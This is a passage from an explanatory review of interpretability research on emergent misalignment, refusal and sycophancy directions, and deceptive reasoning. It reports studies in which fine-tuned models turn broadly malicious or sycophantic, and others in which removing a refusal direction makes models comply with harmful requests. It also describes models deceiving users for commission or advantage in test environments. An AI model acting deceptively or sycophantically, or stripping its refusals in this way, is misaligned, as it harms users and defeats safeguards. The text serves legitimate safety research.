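The estimate starts from mean ablation. Let a be the model's activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the feature's direction, with length 1. The dot product a·d measures how far the activation extends along d. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the completion, so a higher loss means the completion is less probable. Mean ablation would test the feature by replacing a·d with its average, ā·d, and measuring how much L rises.

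Because the dictionary typically has 2 million features, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use first-order attribution instead. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. Ablating the feature moves the activation by (ā − a)·d along d, so the loss should rise by about (g·d)((ā − a)·d). With the sign moved to the front, this is

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A positive δ means that removing the feature would make the completion less probable.

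Suppose activations have only two numbers, with a − ā = (2, 0) and g = (−0.2, −2). A feature with direction (1, 0) is active and has a modest gradient:

δ = −(−0.2)(2) = 0.4

A feature with direction (0, 1) has a gradient ten times as large, but its activation is at its average:

δ = −(−2)(0) = 0

Ranking features by gradient would put the second one first, because increasing it would raise the completion's probability the most, even though it was contributing nothing unusual on this prompt. This is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer attribution to plain gradients. They say gradients find the features that could best cause a completion, while attribution finds the ones that did cause it, because it also requires the feature to be active. For a similar reason, they recommend using completions sampled from the model itself. If another model or a researcher wrote the text, the scores would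 explain something the model had not done.

The good completion serves as a control. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical and only the gradients differ. If g′ is the gradient for the good completion, the difference between the two attributions is

Δδ = −((g − g′)·d)((a − ā)·d)

Let g′ be (0.1, −2). The table adds a third feature, whose direction overlaps with both of the others.

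| Direction | δ, bad completion | δ, good completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.18 | 1.79 | 0.38 |

On the bad completion alone, the overlapping feature gets by far the highest score. This is a side effect of removing its direction, which pushes the second number below its average. The loss is very sensitive to that number, but equally so for the good completion, so most of the score cancels in the difference and (1, 0) scores highest. Such overlaps are unavoidable in practice, since 2 million directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space with several thousand dimensions. Pairing reduces the problem but does not always remove it.

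Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the difference over the prompt's tokens and then over many pairs, so that the quirks of any single prompt matter less.

The formula can also give a positive score to a feature that is less active than usual. If a feature is 2 below its average on the prompt and its gradient for the bad completion is 0.3, then δ = −(0.3)(−2) = 0.6. In principle, attribution could therefore detect the loss of an assistant feature as well as the presence of a toxic one.

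In the paired design, the model is in the same state after reading the prompt, before it writes either completion, and random sampling determines which one it writes. The scores therefore help explain why the bad completion was as probable as it was, relative to the good one. They can't identify a difference in the model's initial state that made one sample go wrong, because there was none.

### Two studies with the same feature at the top

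The first study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution between the two. Many were plainly related to bad behavior. The vocabulary words closest to their directions included "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

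For the second study, the researchers used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. This time they had 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions.

In each study, the researchers then tested the features by steering, subtracting each one from the misbehaving model to see whether its behavior improved and adding each one to a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its behavior got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions in the first study. For comparison, they also steered with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both studies and in both directions, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behavior, and its features had a larger effect on average.

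This is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist than activation differences do. The steering test uses new completions and doesn't depend on the gradient estimate, so attribution could have failed it. Attribution's advantage may be greater after broader fine-tuning, where a model learns many things at once and most of the changes are unrelated to the behavior in question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to work even less well in that case.

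Surprisingly, the same feature ranked first in both studies. Steering with it also increased the bad behavior more than steering with any other feature on either list, raising misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. The words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and the web texts that activate it most are long, emotional political arguments. Steering with it produces aggressive completions, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

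Excessive agreement with a user and open malice may share a cause, as both are over the top in some way. The stronger evidence for this is that the feature ranks first in both attribution rankings, because those scores come from completions that the misbehaving models wrote themselves. The 53% and 40% are weaker evidence because they come from adding the feature to well-behaved models, and a push toward extreme language could make many kinds of answers worse, whatever originally caused the two behaviors. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave the question open and say that the convergence deserves further attention.

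### One cause or several handles

Each way of selecting features has found some that control misalignment:

| Selection | Leading feature for steering | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in activation | Toxic persona | Makes GPT-4o misaligned |
| Largest fall in activation | Assistant persona | Brings misaligned models below 1% misalignment |
| Largest attribution difference | Provocative | Increases misalignment by 53% in an aligned model |

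These features could be parts of one cause. OpenAI speculates that a model takes on a new persona by suppressing its default one, in which case the rise of the toxic persona and the fall of the assistant persona would be parts of the same change. The features could also be separate causes, each responsible for different bad completions. Or they could be directions that all influence the same output without being the reason it occurred.

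Some findings favor a shared mechanism. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 features that controlled misalignment in a Llama model fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They then fine-tuned the original model on other kinds of data, penalizing shifts in those features in the harmful direction. This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behavior in their training data. Features identified in one domain would be very unlikely to have this effect if every domain had its own mechanism.

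Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads that misaligned models have in common. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They patched each copy's heads into the original model one at a time and ranked them by how far they moved the original's activations toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. Replacing each copy's top five heads with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers had less effect in every case. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

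Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models trained on different data have similar misalignment directions in some cases but not in others. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions across datasets in a related setting.

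These results are compatible with those of Haseeb and Tahir, whose three datasets all consist of requests for advice followed by bad answers. Li and colleagues found that datasets in this format produce similar directions, so the shared heads may belong to a mechanism for bad advice, and insecure code may work partly through a different one.

Li and colleagues also dispute that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They found that misalignment weakened as a prompt's activations grew more distant from those of the training data, with an average correlation of about −0.75 across four models. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the average was −0.08. But two of the models had strong correlations in opposite directions, which offset each other in the average, so a prompted persona does not behave uniformly either. Still, the results count against a persona that takes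 over equally on all prompts.

The features don't all produce the same kind of misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature increases recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features does increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behavior. The ten features pointed in more similar directions than random features do, but not in the same direction. However, different directions don't necessarily produce different behaviors. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering directions built by different methods to make models' written reasoning more faithful, and some that were nearly perpendicular had comparable effects.

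The best evidence that misalignment can arise through several routes comes from longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept fine-tuning with the 20 features blocked at layer 20, misalignment gradually returned. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get around the block. Restoring the original model's activations at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment, which indicates that the signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could steer the behavior, and blocking these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. They conclude that the model had learned alternative representations at or before the blocked layer.

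This resembles the "either" network, except that both routes in the toy network existed from the start, whereas here further training may have created or strengthened the second one. The first misaligned model may therefore not have been using both.

These findings best fit several features that influence the model's behavior through partly shared mechanisms. The toxic and assistant personas may still be two aspects of one change, but OpenAI's steering experiments could not test this because they changed one feature at a time. Changing both together would help distinguish these possibilities. If the assistant persona has nothing left to correct once the toxic persona is subtracted, the two probably act through the same mechanism, and if their effects add up, they are more likely to be separate.

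### What the steering checks leave open

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) argues that steering in both directions shows that the toxic persona helps cause misaligned behavior. The two directions support different claims, as denoising and noising do. Adding a feature to an aligned model shows that the feature can produce the behavior, while subtracting it from a misaligned model comes closer to testing whether the model relied on it.

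A feature that can be used to induce misalignment may not be useful for removing it, and vice versa. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at inducing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across domains. Adding back the assistant persona feature repairs misaligned models, but removing features like it does little to an aligned one. The drop in its activation therefore can't fully explain the misalignment, even though reversing that drop was the most effective remedy OpenAI found among the features whose activation fell.

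Steering also measures something different from attribution, which estimates the effect of removing however much of a feature was present on the prompt. In its first sweep, OpenAI steered at every token with 0.4 times the typical size of the whole activation. OpenAI says in a footnote that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", and it may act through computations that the model doesn't normally use. A more direct check would be to mean-ablate each of the top 100 features on the original pairs and see whether the loss changes as predicted. This would take only 100 ablations per pair. If the predictions held, this would show that the features had contributed to those particular completions, which new completions under steering cannot show.

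Steering the features on the shortlist cannot reveal those that the shortlist missed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the first-order estimate is poor on plateaus and suggest integrated gradients or related methods as a refinement, but they use the simple formula. Two redundant features, like a and b in the "either" network, could therefore both score close to zero and never reach the steering stage. This does not affect the comparison with activation differences, because that comparison concerns which list is better rather than whether either is complete.

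Finally, the search covered only a single middle layer, which was a sensible place to start. The features that Vetter and colleagues used to induce misalignment all came from middle layers, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking features at the final layer worked much less well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect almost vanished when steering was moved to layers 24 and 25 of one Qwen model. But a signal need not begin in the layer where it is easiest to control. Haseeb and Tahir traced their misalignment directions at layer 23, and the heads that contributed most were in layers 17 to 22. A feature in a middle layer may likewise be an intermediate step with causes in earlier layers.

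## Refusals: tracing a direction through Qwen2.5-7B

Steering along a direction can change what a model writes, but that alone does not show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Refusals are a good test case because researchers already have a candidate direction. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that in each of several chat models, a single direction controls whether the model refuses. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones much less often.

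Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ask whether such a direction is part of the model's own computation. They study refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with public weights and about 7 billion parameters.

### Before and after the direction

Let v be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the residual stream at one token in a chosen middle layer. Each token then has a single coordinate, z = v·h.

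The reconstruction circuit consists of edges before that layer that bring z back to its normal value after the researchers have disturbed it. The transmission circuit consists of later edges that carry the effect of changing z to the model's words. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu search for both with EAP-IG and report two scores. One is faithfulness, and the other is necessity:

(M_clean − M_ablated) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

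Here M_ablated is the result when the circuit's edges carry corrupted values and everything else stays clean. Low necessity indicates an incomplete circuit, such as one containing only *a* in the "either" network.

For the reconstruction circuit, the clean run is a harmful prompt and the corrupted run is the same prompt with the refusal direction removed. A connected set of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) had a faithfulness of 98.8% and a necessity of 93.9% on 64 prompts not used in the search. Clean values on those edges therefore restore the coordinate along the refusal direction almost entirely. The comparison doesn't show how the model computes that coordinate from a harmful request, because both runs read the same request and differ only in whether the direction was removed.

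To test whether the coordinate matters for refusal, they turned to a separate graph, made up of the 3,000 highest-scoring edges in the same ranking, whether or not these form complete paths. Ablating it lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.94 to −9.73, which is a change from about 140 to 1 in favor to about 17,000 to 1 against. Ablating random graphs of the same size left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers then set only the coordinate back to its clean value at each token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.10, so the share of the loss that this recovered is

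(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

Restoring the whole residual stream at that layer brought the log-odds back to exactly 4.94. This result was guaranteed because the later layers receive the prompt only through that stream.

Restoring the coordinate, by contrast, could have failed. Ablating 3,000 edges can change much more than one number per token, and if refusal had depended on those other changes, restoring that number would have done little. But the search had ranked the edges by their effect on this same coordinate, so the ablation was likely to do most of its damage there. The 94.2% is the share of the damage from this ablation that passed through the coordinate, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say it does not mean that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. Ablating edges chosen for their effect on refusal, without reference to the coordinate, would be a harder test.

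Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran a similar restoration in a model that accepts speech. They removed the refusal direction, added back each prompt's original coordinate, and recovered 95% of the lost refusal margin (how far refusal openings outscore compliant ones at the first token). Adding a random coordinate instead recovered nothing. This is an easier test than the one in Qwen2.5-7B, because the ablation removed little besides the coordinate they restored.

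Foo and Lee could use an early layer's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there changed the margin by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 in a middle layer. When they recalculated the middle-layer direction with naturally worded harmless prompts instead of templated ones, the effect fell from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of it depended on which harmless prompts they used. They conclude that such tests show where the margin depends on the direction, but not where the model computes refusal.

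To find the transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered Qwen2.5-7B away from refusing and looked for the later edges that carried the effect. Because answers that have diverged are hard to compare word by word, the researchers gave the steered and unsteered models the same preceding text at each position and scored only the positions where their most likely next tokens differed. The resulting graph contains 8,000 of the 194,117 candidate edges.

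| Condition | Refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| No steering | 98.4% |
| Full steering | 3.1% |
| Steering acts only through the graph | 9.4% |
| Steering acts only through a random graph | 98.4% |
| Full steering, graph blocked | 98.4% |
| Full steering, random graph blocked | 7.8% |

The graph accounts for nearly all of the steering effect, and steering fails without it. This is strong evidence that steering works through the graph. Ordinary refusals may work through it too, but the experiment does not test that, because the graph was chosen to explain the steered model.

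### One search or two

If the direction marks a real junction in the computation, two searches that meet there should describe refusal with fewer edges than one search from input to output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the two approaches using the same corruption and target. They joined the 699 edges to a newly found graph of 10,000 later edges, then had the model generate answers with clean values only on the circuit.

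| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness | Refusals with only the circuit clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 10,699 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| Direct, same size | 10,699 | 71.1% | 51.6% |
| Direct, complete paths only | 21,605 | 86.5% | 75% |

In the first two rows, the intact model refused 98.4% of the time and the corrupted one 31.3%. The 75% comes from a separate test with only 16 prompts, where the intact model refused all of them and the corrupted one refused none.

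The direct search of equal size did worse even though it could pick edges that don't form complete paths. However, every corruption removed the refusal direction, which favors a method that splits the network at that direction. The first half also passes its whole activation to the second half, not just the coordinate along that direction. The comparison is therefore evidence that this layer is an efficient place to divide the search, but weaker evidence that the later layers use the direction itself.

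### Sycophancy works differently

Steering controls sycophancy in much the same way. The researchers gave the model paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one discouraging them. The difference between its average activations while answering under the two sets of instructions gave the steering direction. Steering against this direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, on a scale from 0 to 100 scored by GPT-4.1-mini. A graph of 2,998 later edges transmitted almost all of the effect: the score was 39.4 when steering acted only through the graph and 80.0 when the graph was blocked.

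The earlier half of the computation is much less compact. The largest connected graph tested for reconstructing this coordinate had 14,656 edges and a faithfulness of 77.1%, below the required 85%.

They then measured how much of the natural difference between the two instructions passes through the direction. While the model processed an answer under the sycophantic instruction, they replaced parts of its state with values from the paired run and measured its preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one. Replacing only the coordinate along the direction removed 29.7% of the difference between the instructions. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The remaining fifth presumably reached the output from the prompt tokens, which the replacement left unchanged. So the direction can be used to control the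 behavior, but replacing it alone leaves more than two-thirds of the natural difference.

Another result supports this. Ablating just 50 edges, chosen by comparing the two instructions, lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating 50 random edges lowered it to 72.0. But the 50 chosen edges reconstructed only 8.7% of the change in the coordinate, so they evidently affected the model's sycophancy mostly in ways that didn't involve the coordinate.

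The 94.2% for refusal was measured from an artificial ablation and the 29.7% for sycophancy from a natural change of instruction, so we can't conclude from these figures that refusal is simple and sycophancy is not. A fair comparison would need the natural version for refusal, with matched harmful and harmless requests. Some of the difference is probably real, since reconstructing the sycophancy coordinate took far more edges even when the corruption changed nothing else.

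### Several refusal directions

Models refuse for many reasons, and a single average over harmful requests may hide the differences. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

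Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The refusals differed mainly in wording. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The effects of removing directions varied more. In Gemma, no single category's direction reversed more than about 14% of the refusals in a test set that mixed all the categories.

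A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the first of three activations makes the model refuse and the other two affect only the wording. Let one category have the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and another (1, 0, 1)/√2, so that their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either one raises the first activation by the same amount. Now take an activation of (1, 0, 1) from the second category and remove its component along the first category's direction:

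(1, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 1)

Half of the refusal signal remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a structure of this kind, with a small core of features active across categories and a longer tail of features specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. They read these features just before the answer began, so earlier stages, such as recognizing that a request is harmful, may be organized differently.

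*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared the same model's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its system prompt is. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart. Ablating features aligned with the first direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating features aligned with the second reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

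This looks like two separate mechanisms, but the result depends on what counts as a refusal. The percentages come from a classifier that detects typical refusal phrases. Grading the same answers with a language model showed that the second ablation had mostly turned formal refusals into evasions, and that Qwen disclosed little more than before. In another test, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while Qwen answered questions about itself. It mostly kept refusing, but words about harm and danger rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with about 1 to 2 when random directions were added. At least part of the difference between the two directions is therefore in phrasing. The samples were also small, with 10 prompts per category to find each direction and 10 to 20 to test it.

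### Why studies place refusal in different layers

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used attribution to locate refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the output channels of the model's MLPs and kept the top 20%, which were dense in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, 31, and sparse in between. The studies addressed different questions, so this result may not conflict with a refusal direction in the middle of the network.

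| Finding | Runs or prompts compared | What the study measured | Candidate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, Qwen2.5-7B | One harmful prompt, with and without the direction | The coordinate in a middle layer | Edges between attention and MLP layers |
| Eleven directions, Gemma-2-9B | Prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, by category | Average activations | Directions |
| Two directions, Gemma-2-9B | Harmful, self-related and neutral prompts | Activations before the answer | Directions and features |
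| Early and final layers, Llama-3.1-8B | One harmful prompt, followed by a refusal or a compliant opening | Next-token probabilities | MLP output channels |

In the Qwen study, the researchers chose the middle layer before the search because the direction there affects refusal. The reconstruction circuit could therefore only contain edges leading up to that layer.

The Llama study holds the prompt fixed and changes the start of the answer, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical in both runs, as in OpenAI's pairs of completions. What the model computed about the request before the answer began therefore cancels out, and the scores reflect how it processes an opening such as an apology compared with one such as "Sure". Early layers may score highly because they process those words first, and the final layer because it acts directly on the next token. Kasliwal and colleagues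 interpret the same pattern as the model forming representations early and committing to an output late. Both interpretations fit the scores, and comparing harmful with harmless prompts under the same attribution method would help to separate them.

The choice of parts matters too. This search scored only MLP channels, so it could not have found attention heads, however important they were.

The study also offers evidence on whether refusal has one mechanism or several. Kasliwal and colleagues selected channels separately for each of five categories of harm, then measured the overlap between two selections as the number of channels in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.571, so two categories shared roughly 73% of their channels on average. Independent random selections of this size would score about 0.11. This agrees with the shared core that Joad and colleagues found,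 although some of the overlap may arise because all five categories used the same refusal and compliance openings.

### Control through a dormant pathway

A direction can also control an output through a route that the network never uses on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that computes three activations from an input x and adds up two of them:

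h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and h₃ carries the signal. No later computation uses h₁, so it is disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0, so it is dormant.

Run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are

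(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the direction carries x. In fact the patch took its variation from h₁, which has no effect, and got its effect from h₂, which never varies. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the indirect object. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. In one MLP layer, patching along the trained direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same step shrank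 the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5% (values above 100% mean that the wrong name takes the lead). They regard the MLP direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction as genuine.

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argue that the test also rejects directions that everyone considers correct. Their example is h₃ in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

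The objection depends on leaving the direction shorter than length 1. Patching along a line normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. The test still can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling (and 2.6 before it). The network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part leaves both directions on the same line. In GPT-2's MLP layers, hundreds of dimensions affect what follows, so the test can distinguish directions there.

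Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a task, so a shift of almost half from one of them is substantial even if the predicted name stays the same. A related experiment on factual recall looks weaker, because it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts.

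These points reflect a disagreement about what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion." That is reasonable if the goal is to learn everything a network can do. But someone tracing a completion that has already occurred wants to know what the network did on that input, and a pathway that was dormant at the time doesn't explain that.

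Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure the problem by comparing the effect of a trained direction with that of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Directions trained with the usual form of DAS often do exceed it. When applied just before the output of six small models on a movie-review task, they had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the natural effect rather than to keep increasing it.

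This check would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2 but not the illusion in the toy network, because the illusion's effect of 4 equals that of the whole state. It would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, since copying the whole stream there gives 123.6%. An excess therefore shows that training has inflated an effect, but not whether the direction is the right one.

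The refusal direction is less exposed to this problem because it is a difference between averages, not a direction trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under fairly restrictive conditions, patching along such a direction shows no excess for small changes. Their result does not cover steering or ablation, the interventions most refusal studies use.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

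Earlier work on facts showed the same gap between controlling an output and locating its source. Causal tracing adds noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer completes a sentence about its location with "Seattle". It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. Researchers inferred that the model stored the fact in the layers whose restoration brought the answer back, and used this to decide which layer's weights to edit.

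*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. It used ROME, a method that inserts a new fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

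Part of the reason is that the average success score for edits was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and measures of success. Hase and colleagues found a relation between tracing and edit success only when they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, and even then the choice of layer predicted success better. Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit of this type can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. It is roughly equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can activate a dormant pathway in that layer.

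Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a control experiment can easily mislead. Earlier work had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations distinguished true answers from false ones. With the original steering method, those heads clearly outperformed random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set, and many random sets did as well as the chosen heads and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 were as effective on their own.

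The same pattern appears in a milder form with refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests more often by editing only their selected channels, then repeated the training with the lowest-ranked channels, which had the least apparent connection to refusal. Averaged over the five categories, refusals in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.8% to 65.0% with the selected channels and to 44.7% with the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma-3-4B, they rose from 22.6% to 69.0% and 65.4%, respectively. The ranking made a clear difference in Llama but little in Gemma.

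The random graphs in Qwen2.5-7B had almost no effect because nobody had trained them to have one. They carried only values the model had computed, with or without steering. They are a fair control for where those values travel, but they cannot show that refusal can be controlled only from the edges the search selected.

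## Deceptive answers: from the deciding sentence to the attention heads

Deception is harder to locate than refusal, which is usually apparent from the first few words of an answer. Reasoning models write dozens of sentences before they answer, and any of them may determine whether the answer is honest. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) therefore trace backward in two stages, first from a deceptive outcome to a sentence in the reasoning, and then from that sentence to attention heads.

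### Finding the sentence

Their method for the first stage is called counterfactual localization. They take a run that ended in deception, cut the reasoning off after sentence k, and have the model write M new continuations from that point. The estimated deception rate is the share that end deceptively:

p̂(k) = (1/M) · Σⱼ 1[continuation j ends deceptively], for j = 1 to M

The bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and M is 50. The change at sentence k is

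Δₖ = p̂(k) − p̂(k − 1)

A sentence is a deceptive commitment juncture if its Δₖ is above 0.3 and an honest one if its Δₖ is below −0.3. With 50 samples, the standard error of each rate is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 0.07. The standard error of the difference between two rates is about 0.10, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors.

Testing every sentence would be expensive, so Merrill and Srivastava use a binary search to find the earliest sentence after which the rate exceeds 0.5. They then spend eight more rounds testing midpoints wherever the rate rises most between two tested sentences. Suppose the reasoning has 16 sentences. After sentence 8, 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive, so the rate is 0.20. After sentence 12 it is 0.84, after sentence 10 it is 0.24, and after sentence 11 it is 0.78. Sentence 11 is a juncture, because

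Δ₁₁ = 0.78 − 0.24 = 0.54

If the rate had instead climbed from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00 over four sentences, the run would have become just as deceptive without any juncture.

If a deceptive answer had already been determined before sentence 11, most continuations from sentence 10 would have been deceptive too. A large jump therefore means that the outcome was still open and that the random choice of words in one sentence largely decided it. This holds even if the reasoning text inaccurately describes the model's computation, because the method measures only how the text affects what comes next.

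Merrill and Srivastava applied the method in five environments. The prompts never tell the model to deceive, but they give it a reason to.

| Environment | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Plays cards face down and claims a rank | Any card that doesn't match the claim |
| Maze Guide | Directs an explorer and earns more the longer the route | Any direction not on a shortest path |
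| Investment Advisor | Recommends products for commission | Recommending the product that is worst for the client and pays the highest commission |
| Car Sales | Answers a buyer's questions about a used car | Choosing to conceal a known defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Responds to a job offer | Claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. For each model and environment, they collected about 2,500 deceptive runs and 2,500 honest ones, in pairs that start from the same situation.

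| Model | Deceptive runs with a deceptive juncture | Average position of the first one | Honest runs with an honest juncture |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the way through | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

In the remaining deceptive runs, no single sentence met the threshold. These made up between 41.8% and 84.0% of deceptive runs depending on the model, and about 65% on average across the four models. In some of them, the rate may have risen gradually, as in the second version of the example. In others, it may have been high from the start. A rate that starts at 0.8 can rise by only 0.2 unless it falls first, so in such a run the prompt has already made deception likely and no later sentence decides it. GPT-OSS-20B's results fit this explanation, since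 a high starting rate can rise only a little in deceptive runs but can fall a lot in honest ones. The search may also have missed some junctures, because it tests only 14 or 15 sentences per run.

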